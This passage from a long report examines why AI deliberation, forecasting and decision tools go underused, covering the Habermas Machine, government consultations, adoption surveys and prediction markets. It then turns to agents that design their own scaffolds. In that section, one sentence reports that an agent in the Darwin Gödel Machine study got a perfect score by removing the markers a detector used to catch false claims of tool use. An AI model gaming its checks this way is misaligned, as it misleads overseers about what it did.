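3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model looks at one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the statements.
4. **Simulated election.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the statements to show the group.
5. **Real vote.** The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
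6. **Criticism and revision.** Each person privately criticises the winner. The models use the criticisms to write and select new versions, and the group votes again.

A language model often writes several versions of the same idea, so the voting rule must keep similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose nine people choose between two versions of statement A and one of statement B. Five prefer both versions of A to B, and four prefer B. If each person voted only for their favourite, A's supporters might split 3 to 2, and B would win with 4 votes. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use, compares statements in pairs. Both versions of A beat B by 5 to 4, so B loses.

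Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, further trained on participants' ratings and rankings. In the team's own comparison, they did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The scaffold and the specialised training therefore mattered more than using the latest model.

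The first demonstration was an earlier version, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues published in November 2022 in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Their system had Chinchilla write 16 statements, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each one, and chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Participants preferred its statements to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. This was a low bar, because people had written those opinions to express their own views, not to find a compromise. But the system was already working when OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. DeepMind had announced Chinchilla in March 2022, so the elicitation lag measured from that model was about eight months.

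### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a large bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. But the mediators were not professionals, and this test left out the round of criticism.

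The team also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index subtracts the percentage of people on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 80 − 20 = 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the index rises by 40 points, so the average effect amounts to roughly one such switch for every five times a group discussed a question. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become less divided.

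An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator draft a shared position, whether human or AI. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it writes in seconds what took people several minutes. It could in principle handle hundreds of opinions, but the team tested it only on groups of up to five.

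Minority views had some influence on the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

In spring 2023, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one did not, and the machine can't check facts. A misinformed group can therefore agree on a misinformed statement, which is a serious weakness in a tool for making decisions.

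### What critics object to

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement. Participants write alone, never talk to each other, and only supply opinions and rate statements. He also thinks that Google benefits from publicity about a socially useful AI, because it could weaken demands for regulation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the relationships between people who deliberate. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other.

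According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, argues that training a system to seek consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and points out that Habermas did not make consensus its goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record where people disagree. This partly answers the objection, since a clear list of disagreements would be useful to a committee. But the machine still selects statements for approval, and people may approve of a vague one.

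In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the more technical problem that different voting rules can produce very different choices from the same opinions (quoted in Pearce, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*). Suppose three people would rate statement A at 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and statement B at 5, 5 and 5. A has the higher average, 5.3 against 5, but B is better for the least satisfied person. Somebody has to choose the rule, and participants who think the machine is neutral may not realise that. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg suspected that people trusted the system partly because they misunderstood such choices. The rule may matter less in practice, since Bakker and colleagues tried several rules of this kind and found no reliable difference in people's average or lowest ratings.

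### Three other designs

In Polis, an open-source tool, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Because it works from votes, it doesn't need a language model, but it misses much of what people mean. It counts two wordings of the same proposal as separate statements and doesn't capture the reasons behind a vote.

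Generative social choice, a method from Fish and colleagues, produces several statements instead of one. According to *Habermolt* (2026), the method's main attraction is a guarantee that the statements represent people's opinions proportionally. Suppose 100 residents get five statements, each representing 20 people. If any 20 residents would all strongly support some statement, at least one of them must get a statement they like at least as much. The guarantee depends on the language model writing good statements and correctly predicting what people would support.

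In the third design, a language model summarises thousands of free-text responses by sorting them into themes and reporting how common each one is. This design is the easiest to add to an ordinary public consultation, because people respond as they always have. The other designs take more effort, because participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* points out that AI speeds up the mediator but doesn't reduce this effort.

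### What governments did with the results

| Case | What the software did | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan, from 2015 | Polis grouped people by their votes | Informed government action |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025 | Polis grouped votes, and a language model summarised ideas | Informed a long-term local plan |
| UK water review, 2025 | Consult sorted over 50,000 responses | Officials formally considered the responses |
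| Engaged California, fire recovery, 2025 | Gathered and organised over 1,300 comments | Informed state and local officials |
| Engaged California, state employees, 2025 | Gathered ideas from over 1,400 people | Informed the state, on the governor's orders |

None of these results were binding. vTaiwan, a public participation project in Taiwan, used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, years before a language model could have summarised the comments. The project became the standard example of digital deliberation, but other governments were slow to copy it, so the delay can't be entirely due to AI.

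The British government's Consult tool had a clearer place in an official process, because officials had to go through more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government says that Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking its work (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). That is less than two seconds of checking per response, so the experts can't have read them all.

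Checking an AI summary against a random sample of comments can easily miss errors about small groups. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of them about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a general category such as "community impact". Someone who checked it by reading 100 random comments would expect to see only two of the 200, and might not notice that the summary left out the neighbourhood.

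California has gone furthest in making public deliberation permanent. It announced Engaged California in February 2025 (Sarabi, 2025, *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*). The first round asked people affected by the Los Angeles fires what they needed. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, more than 900 people took part and weighed 19 policy options. The piece claims that the resulting action plan is already shaping decisions, such as moving power lines underground, but officials might have made those decisions anyway. In *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the California Office of Data and Innovation promises only that the priorities will "inform and guide" officials.

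AI probably saved little time in that round. A person spending two minutes on each of the 1,300 comments could read them all in about 43 hours, while the deliberation took six months. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, judged the pilot a success, although his organisation, Carnegie California, had worked with the state on the programme.

The second round began in July 2025, when the governor ordered the state's data office to collect employees' ideas for making government more efficient. More than 1,400 employees took part over ten weeks, according to ACSS's *“Engaged California” Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026). In May 2026 the governor announced a third round, open to the whole state, on how AI is affecting work.

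CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) records that the programme became law on 19 September 2026. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2103 (Irwin)* (2026), the April version of the bill had the leaders of both chambers and a cabinet secretary choose the topics, and required the data office to report every year on what had happened to earlier recommendations. However, the deliberations would go ahead only if the legislature funded them, and the recommendations would only "inform" policy, so officials would not have to follow them.

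Parliaments have adopted AI faster for their own work than for public deliberation. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary Inter-Parliamentary Union figures in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is preparing a platform that gives secure access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral for legislative work. These tools help politicians and staff with their existing work, but none gives the public a larger say.

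### Does the public distrust AI mediation?

Distrust of AI is a barrier. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. People told that AI would help run a deliberation were less willing to join than those offered one run by humans, and they expected its quality to be lower. The effect depended on attitudes to AI, so using AI could change who takes part. If sceptics decline to join, the result will overrepresent enthusiasts, even if the software treats every participant fairly.

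These people were judging a description, however, and those who have tried AI mediation tend to like it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated discussions with an AI moderator on Stanford's platform as highly as those with human moderators. Users of the Habermas Machine also said they usually felt they had influenced the outcome. But all of these participants had agreed to take part, so the most distrustful people may have been missing.

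Participants also have good reason to distrust these tools. Someone who spends an hour writing to the government can't tell whether an AI summary included their point. Weinberg recommends showing people how the software classified their contribution and letting them correct mistakes. Builders could add this without a better model, although someone would have to handle the corrections.

Distrust has not stopped governments from using AI to sort comments, perhaps because officials still appear to make the decision. Distrust would matter much more if a government wanted to treat an AI-written statement as the public's position, because people who lost out could then blame the AI.

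### Procurement, manipulation and missing evidence

Weinberg attributes much of the delay to how governments buy software. Public bodies often lack the staff to write a precise specification or audit what a company delivers, and no international standard exists for AI deliberation tools. Britain built Consult itself and California runs its programme through its own data office, which fits his account. But two successes from governments with technical staff don't show how many others tried to buy a tool and gave up. Weinberg also reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute, so even local governments can obtain the software.

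Manipulation is a stronger reason for caution. A language model lets one person send hundreds of different objections, and Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an AI tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. He suggests limiting each citizen to one contribution, which would stop repeat submissions but not dishonest opinions. The Habermas Machine relies on people being sincere, and Tessler and colleagues warn that some of them could learn through repeated use how to influence the result. The organiser can manipulate a deliberation too, by choosing the question, the participants or the voting rule.

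The more influence a consultation has over a decision, the more reason people have to manipulate it. Flooding a consultation with responses could gain a developer a great deal if the result decides a planning dispute, but it is hardly worthwhile if the result only informs a minister. Fear of manipulation therefore better explains why governments keep these results advisory than why they use the tools so little.

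Evidence from use outside experiments is also weak. In January 2026, more than three years after the first demonstration, Tessler and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real decision was at stake. They also say the system's statements should be proposals, not become binding policy on their own. Better models can't settle that question, because there is no correct answer against which to test a statement of a group's position. Tessler and colleagues suggest starting with universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations, where a bad result would do less damage.

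### Who has to use the answer?

The cases in the table differ most in whether anybody needed the result. British officials had to process the responses to the water review with or without an AI tool. California's data office had an order from the governor. Without such a duty, the office that runs a deliberation has to persuade another office to care about the result, and that office may have its own plans, lobbyists and budget.

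Institutions were failing to act on public input before language models existed. Weinberg describes a recurrent criticism of public participation, that citizens deliberate and make recommendations but the institution then responds unclearly or not at all. An article excerpted by The Living Library argues that politicians often ignore the public because they have no incentive to listen, and that collecting more opinions can merely create a "veneer of legitimacy". If so, better summaries of public opinion won't help, because politicians aren't ignoring the public for lack of information.

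When a body does have authority, public deliberation can change a decision even without AI. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others helped redesign the American system for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. AI might have shortened the rounds of consultation, though probably not the negotiations between them.

The lack of a mandate is therefore the best single explanation, although the evidence is a handful of cases and nobody has compared similar institutions with and without a mandate. The lack of a mandate also explains why parliaments first adopted AI for their internal work. Forecasting tools may have the same difficulty in a ministry if no official has to read the forecasts before making a decision.

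### How Community Notes avoided the problem

On the social network X, users can write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

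A note's helpfulness score rises when people on both sides like it, because the viewpoint term can't explain that pattern. If only one side likes the note, that term explains most of its ratings and the score stays low. X displays the note once the score passes a threshold, originally about 0.4, and no editor has to approve it.

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 and was showing notes to users worldwide by December 2022. One company designed the algorithm, owned the website and decided what happened to high-scoring notes, so it didn't need a public tender or another organisation's consent. Tessler and colleagues cite research that found the notes effective at identifying low-quality information. They also cite early evidence that a tool like the Habermas Machine could improve the notes.

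The comparison with government has limits, because a note only adds context to a post, while a policy can take away people's money or rights. X's owner can also change the algorithm or switch it off, which would be unacceptable for a public vote. But governments could copy the automatic link between a result and an action without giving up control of the decision. Before a deliberation begins, a city council could promise to hold a recorded vote on any proposal that wins enough support across opposing groups. Councillors could still reject the proposal, but they would have to do so in public.

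## Why do tools that work go unused?

By official figures, about three quarters of American firms don't use AI, and most of the others use it in only a few parts of the business. Price explains little of this, since the basic versions of the main assistants are free. The larger obstacles seem to be that managers haven't asked staff to use the tools and that nobody's job depends on acting on the results. Organisations neglected good human forecasts for similar reasons, long before AI could make good ones.

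### What OpenAI measured

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), which uses "overhang" to mean how far typical use falls short of what the tools can do. OpenAI measures this in reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The heavier user used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that heavy users also sent more than twice as many messages.

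OpenAI's proxy compares two groups of users, so it doesn't measure the overhang, the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up emails would gain nothing from seven times as much reasoning. A direct measure would count the tasks that the median subscriber did slowly or badly by hand and that the model could have done well. OpenAI admits that its proxy is imperfect, but thinks the true overhang is larger, since its own employees use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber. But those employees build AI, so their work may suit it unusually well.

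OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The same report advertises its services to governments in education, health and cyber security, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks a clear market. If people can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, he argues, it hasn't changed their lives. OpenAI's token counts fit his explanation and the company's equally well.

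Other figures from OpenAI are better evidence that people neglect tools they already have. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, whose employers had already paid for it, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Most had tried all three at least once, but some had never used search or reasoning, which research tools depend on.

OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the top tenth of firms by usage now generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Coding agents probably account for much of the change, because they write long programs and produced 64% of the output tokens that business customers used in June. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence about how much firms use AI for forecasting or research.

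### What independent surveys found

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes whether they have recently used AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. By early October the share had reached 24.6%, according to a chart of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so firms adopted AI slightly faster than they had expected. Earlier figures are much lower but not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, rather than in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

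Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. But firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI had it in only one to three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, and 45% used AI for strategy and business development. That is roughly 8% of all firms, since about 18% used AI at the time, and some of those probably used it to draft sales pitches rather than to weigh decisions. Only about a tenth of the businesses answered, so the percentages are less certain than a sample of 117,000 suggests.

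Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Mind the Gap*, an NBER working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), reports survey results from employed people in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of the Americans and 32% of the Europeans said they used generative AI for their jobs. Including non-users, the Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using it, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Workers in Germany, France and Italy spent less than a third of that.

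*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found the most widespread use of AI and the clearest sign that it isn't yet paying off. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, and 80% of those who used it in their own work said it made them more productive. Only 37% credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Half of the users also said AI helped them make better decisions, but this is only their own impression.

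Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

| Who answered, in 2026 | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes (Kent Applied) | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees (Willison) | The same | 40.7% |
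| US workers (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI for their job | 43% |
| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme (The Tribune) | Any use in the business | 86% |
| Respondents to McKinsey's survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

Much of the spread between surveys comes from whom they count. The Census Bureau gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. Weighting firms by number of employees raises last winter's share from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. McKinsey's respondents were mostly senior. Among those who used AI in their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know more than junior staff about the firm's plans but less about its daily work. In any of these surveys, a firm can also count as using AI if one employee occasionally drafts an email with ChatGPT. The share of working hours spent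 using AI is a better measure of how much people rely on it, and that share is still small everywhere.

### Why new technologies pay off slowly

Economists often illustrate their standard explanation for such delays with the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity did so little for American factories in its first decades. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by the early 1920s electric motors supplied just over half of the factories' mechanical power.

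In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shafts. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work instead of crowded around a shaft. That required new buildings, and owners had little reason to replace buildings that still made money.

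*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how productivity statistics understate the value of a new technology at first and overstate it later. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year reorganising its work around a new tool. The firm produces 10% less with the same staff, and its measured productivity falls by 10% because statisticians don't count the new procedures as an investment. If the firm later produces 15% more than it did at the start, its measured productivity rises by 28% from the low point.

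McKinsey's survey results, with productive individuals but flat profits, look like the bottom of a J-curve. The results could look the same if people overrated the help they got, or spent the time they saved on work of little value. On the J-curve, profits should eventually rise, so later profit figures will help to decide between these explanations. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots grew from 38% to 44%, while the share reporting any effect on profit did not change, but one year is too short to rule out a later rise.

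In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building applications and from adoption, and expect adoption to take decades because it is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan that few people start the week by redesigning how they spend their time from scratch, and that the routines that help them get daily work done also make change harder.

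A ministry that adds an AI forecast to its usual briefing papers is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. To get more from the forecast, officials would have to ask for it while the options are still open, compare the options, and update the numbers as events unfold. Most of this means changing when and how the ministry decides, and none of it requires a better model.

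### Hasn't AI spread faster than anything before it?

The best objection to this history is that general assistants have already broken its pattern. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, claims in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in under three years, spreading faster than the internet did. Nielsen (2026), in *AI Use in the Real World*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, much faster than the personal computer or the smartphone. People could start using these assistants by opening a web page on a device they already owned, with no factory to rebuild.

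Narayanan and Kapoor replied to an earlier version of this argument. Surveys in 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Early computers were also expensive, so buying one was a stronger commitment than trying a free website. Bick and colleagues' figure for early 2026 is 5.2% of working hours, which is above the 2024 range and suggests that use is growing quickly from a very low base.

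The objection holds better for individuals than for organisations. Across seven countries, Bick and colleagues found that 51% of workers used AI outside their jobs but only 34% used it for work. The same people were slower to adopt it where an employer had a say. Even so, the share of European Union firms using any kind of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 20%, which is fast for organisations but slow compared with the spread of ChatGPT.

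A forecasting, research or decision tool that one person can use alone can spread as fast as ChatGPT did, especially if it is a feature within ChatGPT. Tools whose output matters only if a committee acts on it spread more slowly, because committees take longer to adopt them.

### Accurate forecasts that organisations didn't use

Organisations have had access to good forecasts for decades, so their experience shows whether accuracy is enough to get a tool used. In the late 1990s, Hewlett-Packard let a few dozen employees bet on future sales in an internal prediction market. Chen and Plott (2002) reported that the market was more accurate than the company's official forecast in six of eight cases. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than the experts'. Internal markets nevertheless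 remained rare, and Google let its first one lapse before employees started another.

US intelligence agencies funded a public tournament that made superforecasters famous, and ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) interviewed officials about the market and attributed its limited influence more to obstacles inside the agencies than to the quality of its forecasts.

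One cause is that the questions often miss the decision. As Telling the Future (2026) explains, decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. Even a relevant probability matters only if it can change what someone does. Suppose a water authority can spend £2 million on drought preparations that would prevent £10 million of damage. It should prepare whenever:

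probability of drought > £2 million ÷ £10 million = 20%

The authority should prepare if the probability is above 20%, so a better forecast that moves it from 30% to 45% doesn't change the decision. One that moves it from 25% to 15% saves the £2 million that preparing would have cost. Forecasting tournaments reward both improvements, but only the second helps the authority. People who write forecasting questions without knowing the threshold can't tell which ones are worth asking.

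Forecasts can also threaten the people who are supposed to use them. A manager who has promised to finish a project by June gains nothing when colleagues put the chance of that at 15%. If the manager carries on and the project is late, the forecast proves the manager was warned, whereas without it the delay might have looked like bad luck. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted prediction markets since the 1980s, considers such resistance a main reason companies drop them. The employees who best understand a project's problems often report to the person an honest forecast would embarrass.

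Forecasts may also go unused because, as with many public deliberations, nobody has a duty to respond to them. Officials seldom suffer for ignoring a good forecast, but they have to explain an unusual decision if they follow one that turns out to be wrong.

The evidence for these causes comes mostly from case studies and from people who ran forecasting projects and may prefer to blame their customers. Some markets probably closed because they took up staff time and answered questions of little value. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, expects AI to help with the first cause, since software can analyse many alternatives more cheaply than teams of human forecasters can. A lower price won't help when managers would rather not ask the question.

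### Who buys AI forecasts now?

Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers because they can move fast when they see a way to make money. Toby Shevlane of Mantic said that some of its customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in that company's industry might develop, and has worked for the British government. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, who earlier ran a prediction market at Google, sees people who decide which medical treatments to fund as possible customers. These are the founders' own accounts, and they gave no prices or contract sizes.

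A forecasting system is easy to sell to a fund because the fund has none of the problems that made the internal markets fail. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the system correctly puts the chance at 55%. Each contract then earns 5 cents on average, so a fund that stakes $1 million across many such bets can expect to make about $100,000. The trader who reads the forecast can act on it within minutes, and the fund can tell from its results whether the system is worth its fee.

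A health agency that bought a better epidemic forecast would earn nothing from it, and could never be sure that the forecast had improved the outcome. A poor country's health ministry, or a voter trying to judge a policy, has even less money for such tools. Unless a government or charity buys them, tools like these will be the last to come into use, however good the AI systems become.

Revenue from trading will help fund some of the work, since the same search tools and calibration serve any customer. But traders mostly bet on events they can't influence, so they give forecasting companies little reason to improve the causal forecasts that a public body needs. A fund profits from a forecast only while others don't have it, so it has reason to keep its best forecasts secret.

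### Awareness, trust, incentive and permission

People leave tools alone for different reasons, and a remedy for one does little for another.

| What is missing | Typical sign | Evidence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Staff don't know what the tool can do | Some users of ChatGPT Enterprise had never tried search | Demonstrations on the office's own questions |
| Trust | They know, but doubt the answers | Professionals still check every citation | Published track records |
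| Incentive | They believe the answers, but gain nothing by acting | Accurate company markets lapsed | A named person who must respond to forecasts |
| Permission | They would use it, but don't know if they may | 74% of the AI users in Goldman Sachs' survey had no formal policy for employees | A written policy and an approved tool |

People's knowledge of what AI tools can do goes out of date quickly. In June 2026 Kevin Scott of Microsoft said that much of what he was doing with coding agents had been impossible the previous November, so someone who tried them a year earlier and gave up would have the wrong idea of them. JBizNews reports that nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to their business, but this figure is hard to interpret because some of those firms will be right and others may never have looked.

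Persuading more people to trust a decision tool helps only if they follow the right advice, and could otherwise do harm. Bick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Otis and others gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser built on GPT-4. The adviser raised revenues by 15% for entrepreneurs who were already doing well and lowered them by 10% for weaker performers. Both groups had received similar advice, and the researchers traced the difference to which recommendations people chose to follow.

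The strongest evidence for permission and incentive comes from Bick and colleagues' survey. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. Providing tools without encouragement was associated with a smaller rise, from 10% to 21%. Training made no difference after accounting for encouragement and tools, which counts against ignorance as the main obstacle. Differences in encouragement accounted statistically for 80% of the average gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. This is a correlation, and some managers surely encourage AI because it already suits their staff's work. "Encouragement" is also vague, since a manager can use one email to tell staff that a tool exists, allow them to use it and hint that using it will help their careers.

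A large employer could run an experiment to find out why its offices don't use a forecasting tool that works. It could show one group of offices what the tool can do. A second group would also see the tool's track record, and a third would see both and get explicit permission to use it. A fourth would get all of this and also have to record a forecast before each major decision and explain any choice that goes against it. If only the fourth group starts to decide differently, a more accurate model would have made little difference in the other three.

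## Will agents that build their own scaffolds close the gap?

An agent that can write software can also write the software around a model. It can draft a prompt or a program, run it on test questions, study the failures and revise it without a human developer. If agents did this as soon as each new model came out, the wait for a working tool might fall from months to days. So far, this method has raised scores on the tasks used to tune the prompt or program, but the gains tend to shrink on new tasks. In forecasting, an automatically tuned prompt did worse in live use than the ordinary prompt.

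### How the search works

Self-scaffolding means that a model designs, writes or improves its own scaffold. Most systems use a loop that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out as an algorithm:

1. The developer starts an archive with a few simple scaffolds and their scores.
2. A model, called the meta agent, sees part of the archive and writes a new scaffold.
3. The system runs the new scaffold on tasks with known answers and scores it.
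4. The scaffold and its score go into the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the best scaffold. The model inside it stays the same throughout.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced the idea of searching through scaffolds written as code. Its meta agent describes a new design in words, writes the code, checks twice that the design is new, and can then refine it up to five times. It looks for interesting designs as well as high scores, since an odd scaffold may contain a part that later ones can use. The best designs beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points in mathematics.

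A year later Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own code, so that as it got better at coding it also got better at improving itself. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. In a side experiment that matters for epistemic tools, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming that it had used tools when it had not. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector looked for.

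In the more recent *Meta-Harness* (2026), the meta agent can open the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt, whereas previous methods often supplied only a summary. It can therefore trace a failure to, for example, a search result that the scaffold dropped ten steps earlier. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) divides the work between an agent that does the task, one that diagnoses what went wrong and one that rewrites the scaffold. A second loop is meant to improve this procedure across many tasks.

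*Dream-RSI* (2026) reports one of the better recent results. It used Claude Opus 4.8 both to design scaffolds and to run inside them, and raised the score on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5% to 80.9%. Claude Code scored 75% and Meta-Harness scored 79%. With two runs per task, successes rose from 129 to 144 out of 178, about three more than Meta-Harness achieved. The search for better scaffolds used the same 89 tasks as the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks.

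### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested this on the same benchmark. The researchers searched for scaffolds on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best one, and kept 34 for the final test. In that test, the new scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4. A test this small could miss a modest improvement, but these changes are much smaller than the large gains that appear when the search and test tasks are the same.

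Other studies found partial transfer. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent spent four rounds improving Claude Code's scaffold on three tasks in making computer systems run better. *MemoHarness* (2026) took a scaffold developed on Terminal-Bench and tried it on quite different tests. The studies use different scoring scales, so changes in score can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Where the finished scaffold ran | Change in score |
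|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Scores* | The three tasks used in the search | +0.12 |
| | Other tasks of the same kind | +0.06 |
| | Tasks of the same kind, with a different model | +0.03 |
| | Unrelated tasks | No clear gain |
| *MemoHarness* | SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | +0.059 |
| | MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | +0.030 |

A scaffold may contain both general habits that help with almost any task, such as "run the program before reporting success", and tricks that help only with particular tasks, such as a note about one program's settings. That would explain the pattern in the first study. For an epistemic tool, a search on questions about elections may therefore produce a scaffold that is no better at questions about epidemics.

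Longer searches can make the problem worse. *EMHO* (2026), which improves scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects, found that in several runs the score on the tasks used in the search held steady or kept rising while the score on new tasks levelled off or fell. The final scaffolds still beat the original ones. A developer can limit this by regularly testing the scaffold on new tasks and stopping the search when the score no longer improves. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every round, so that a change has to work for all of them.

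Saving money on tokens may be an easier goal for an automatic search than improving answers, because tokens are easy to count. *SoL-Pi* (2026) searches for scaffolds that do a task equally well with fewer tokens, and reports preliminary evidence that the savings carry over to new tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

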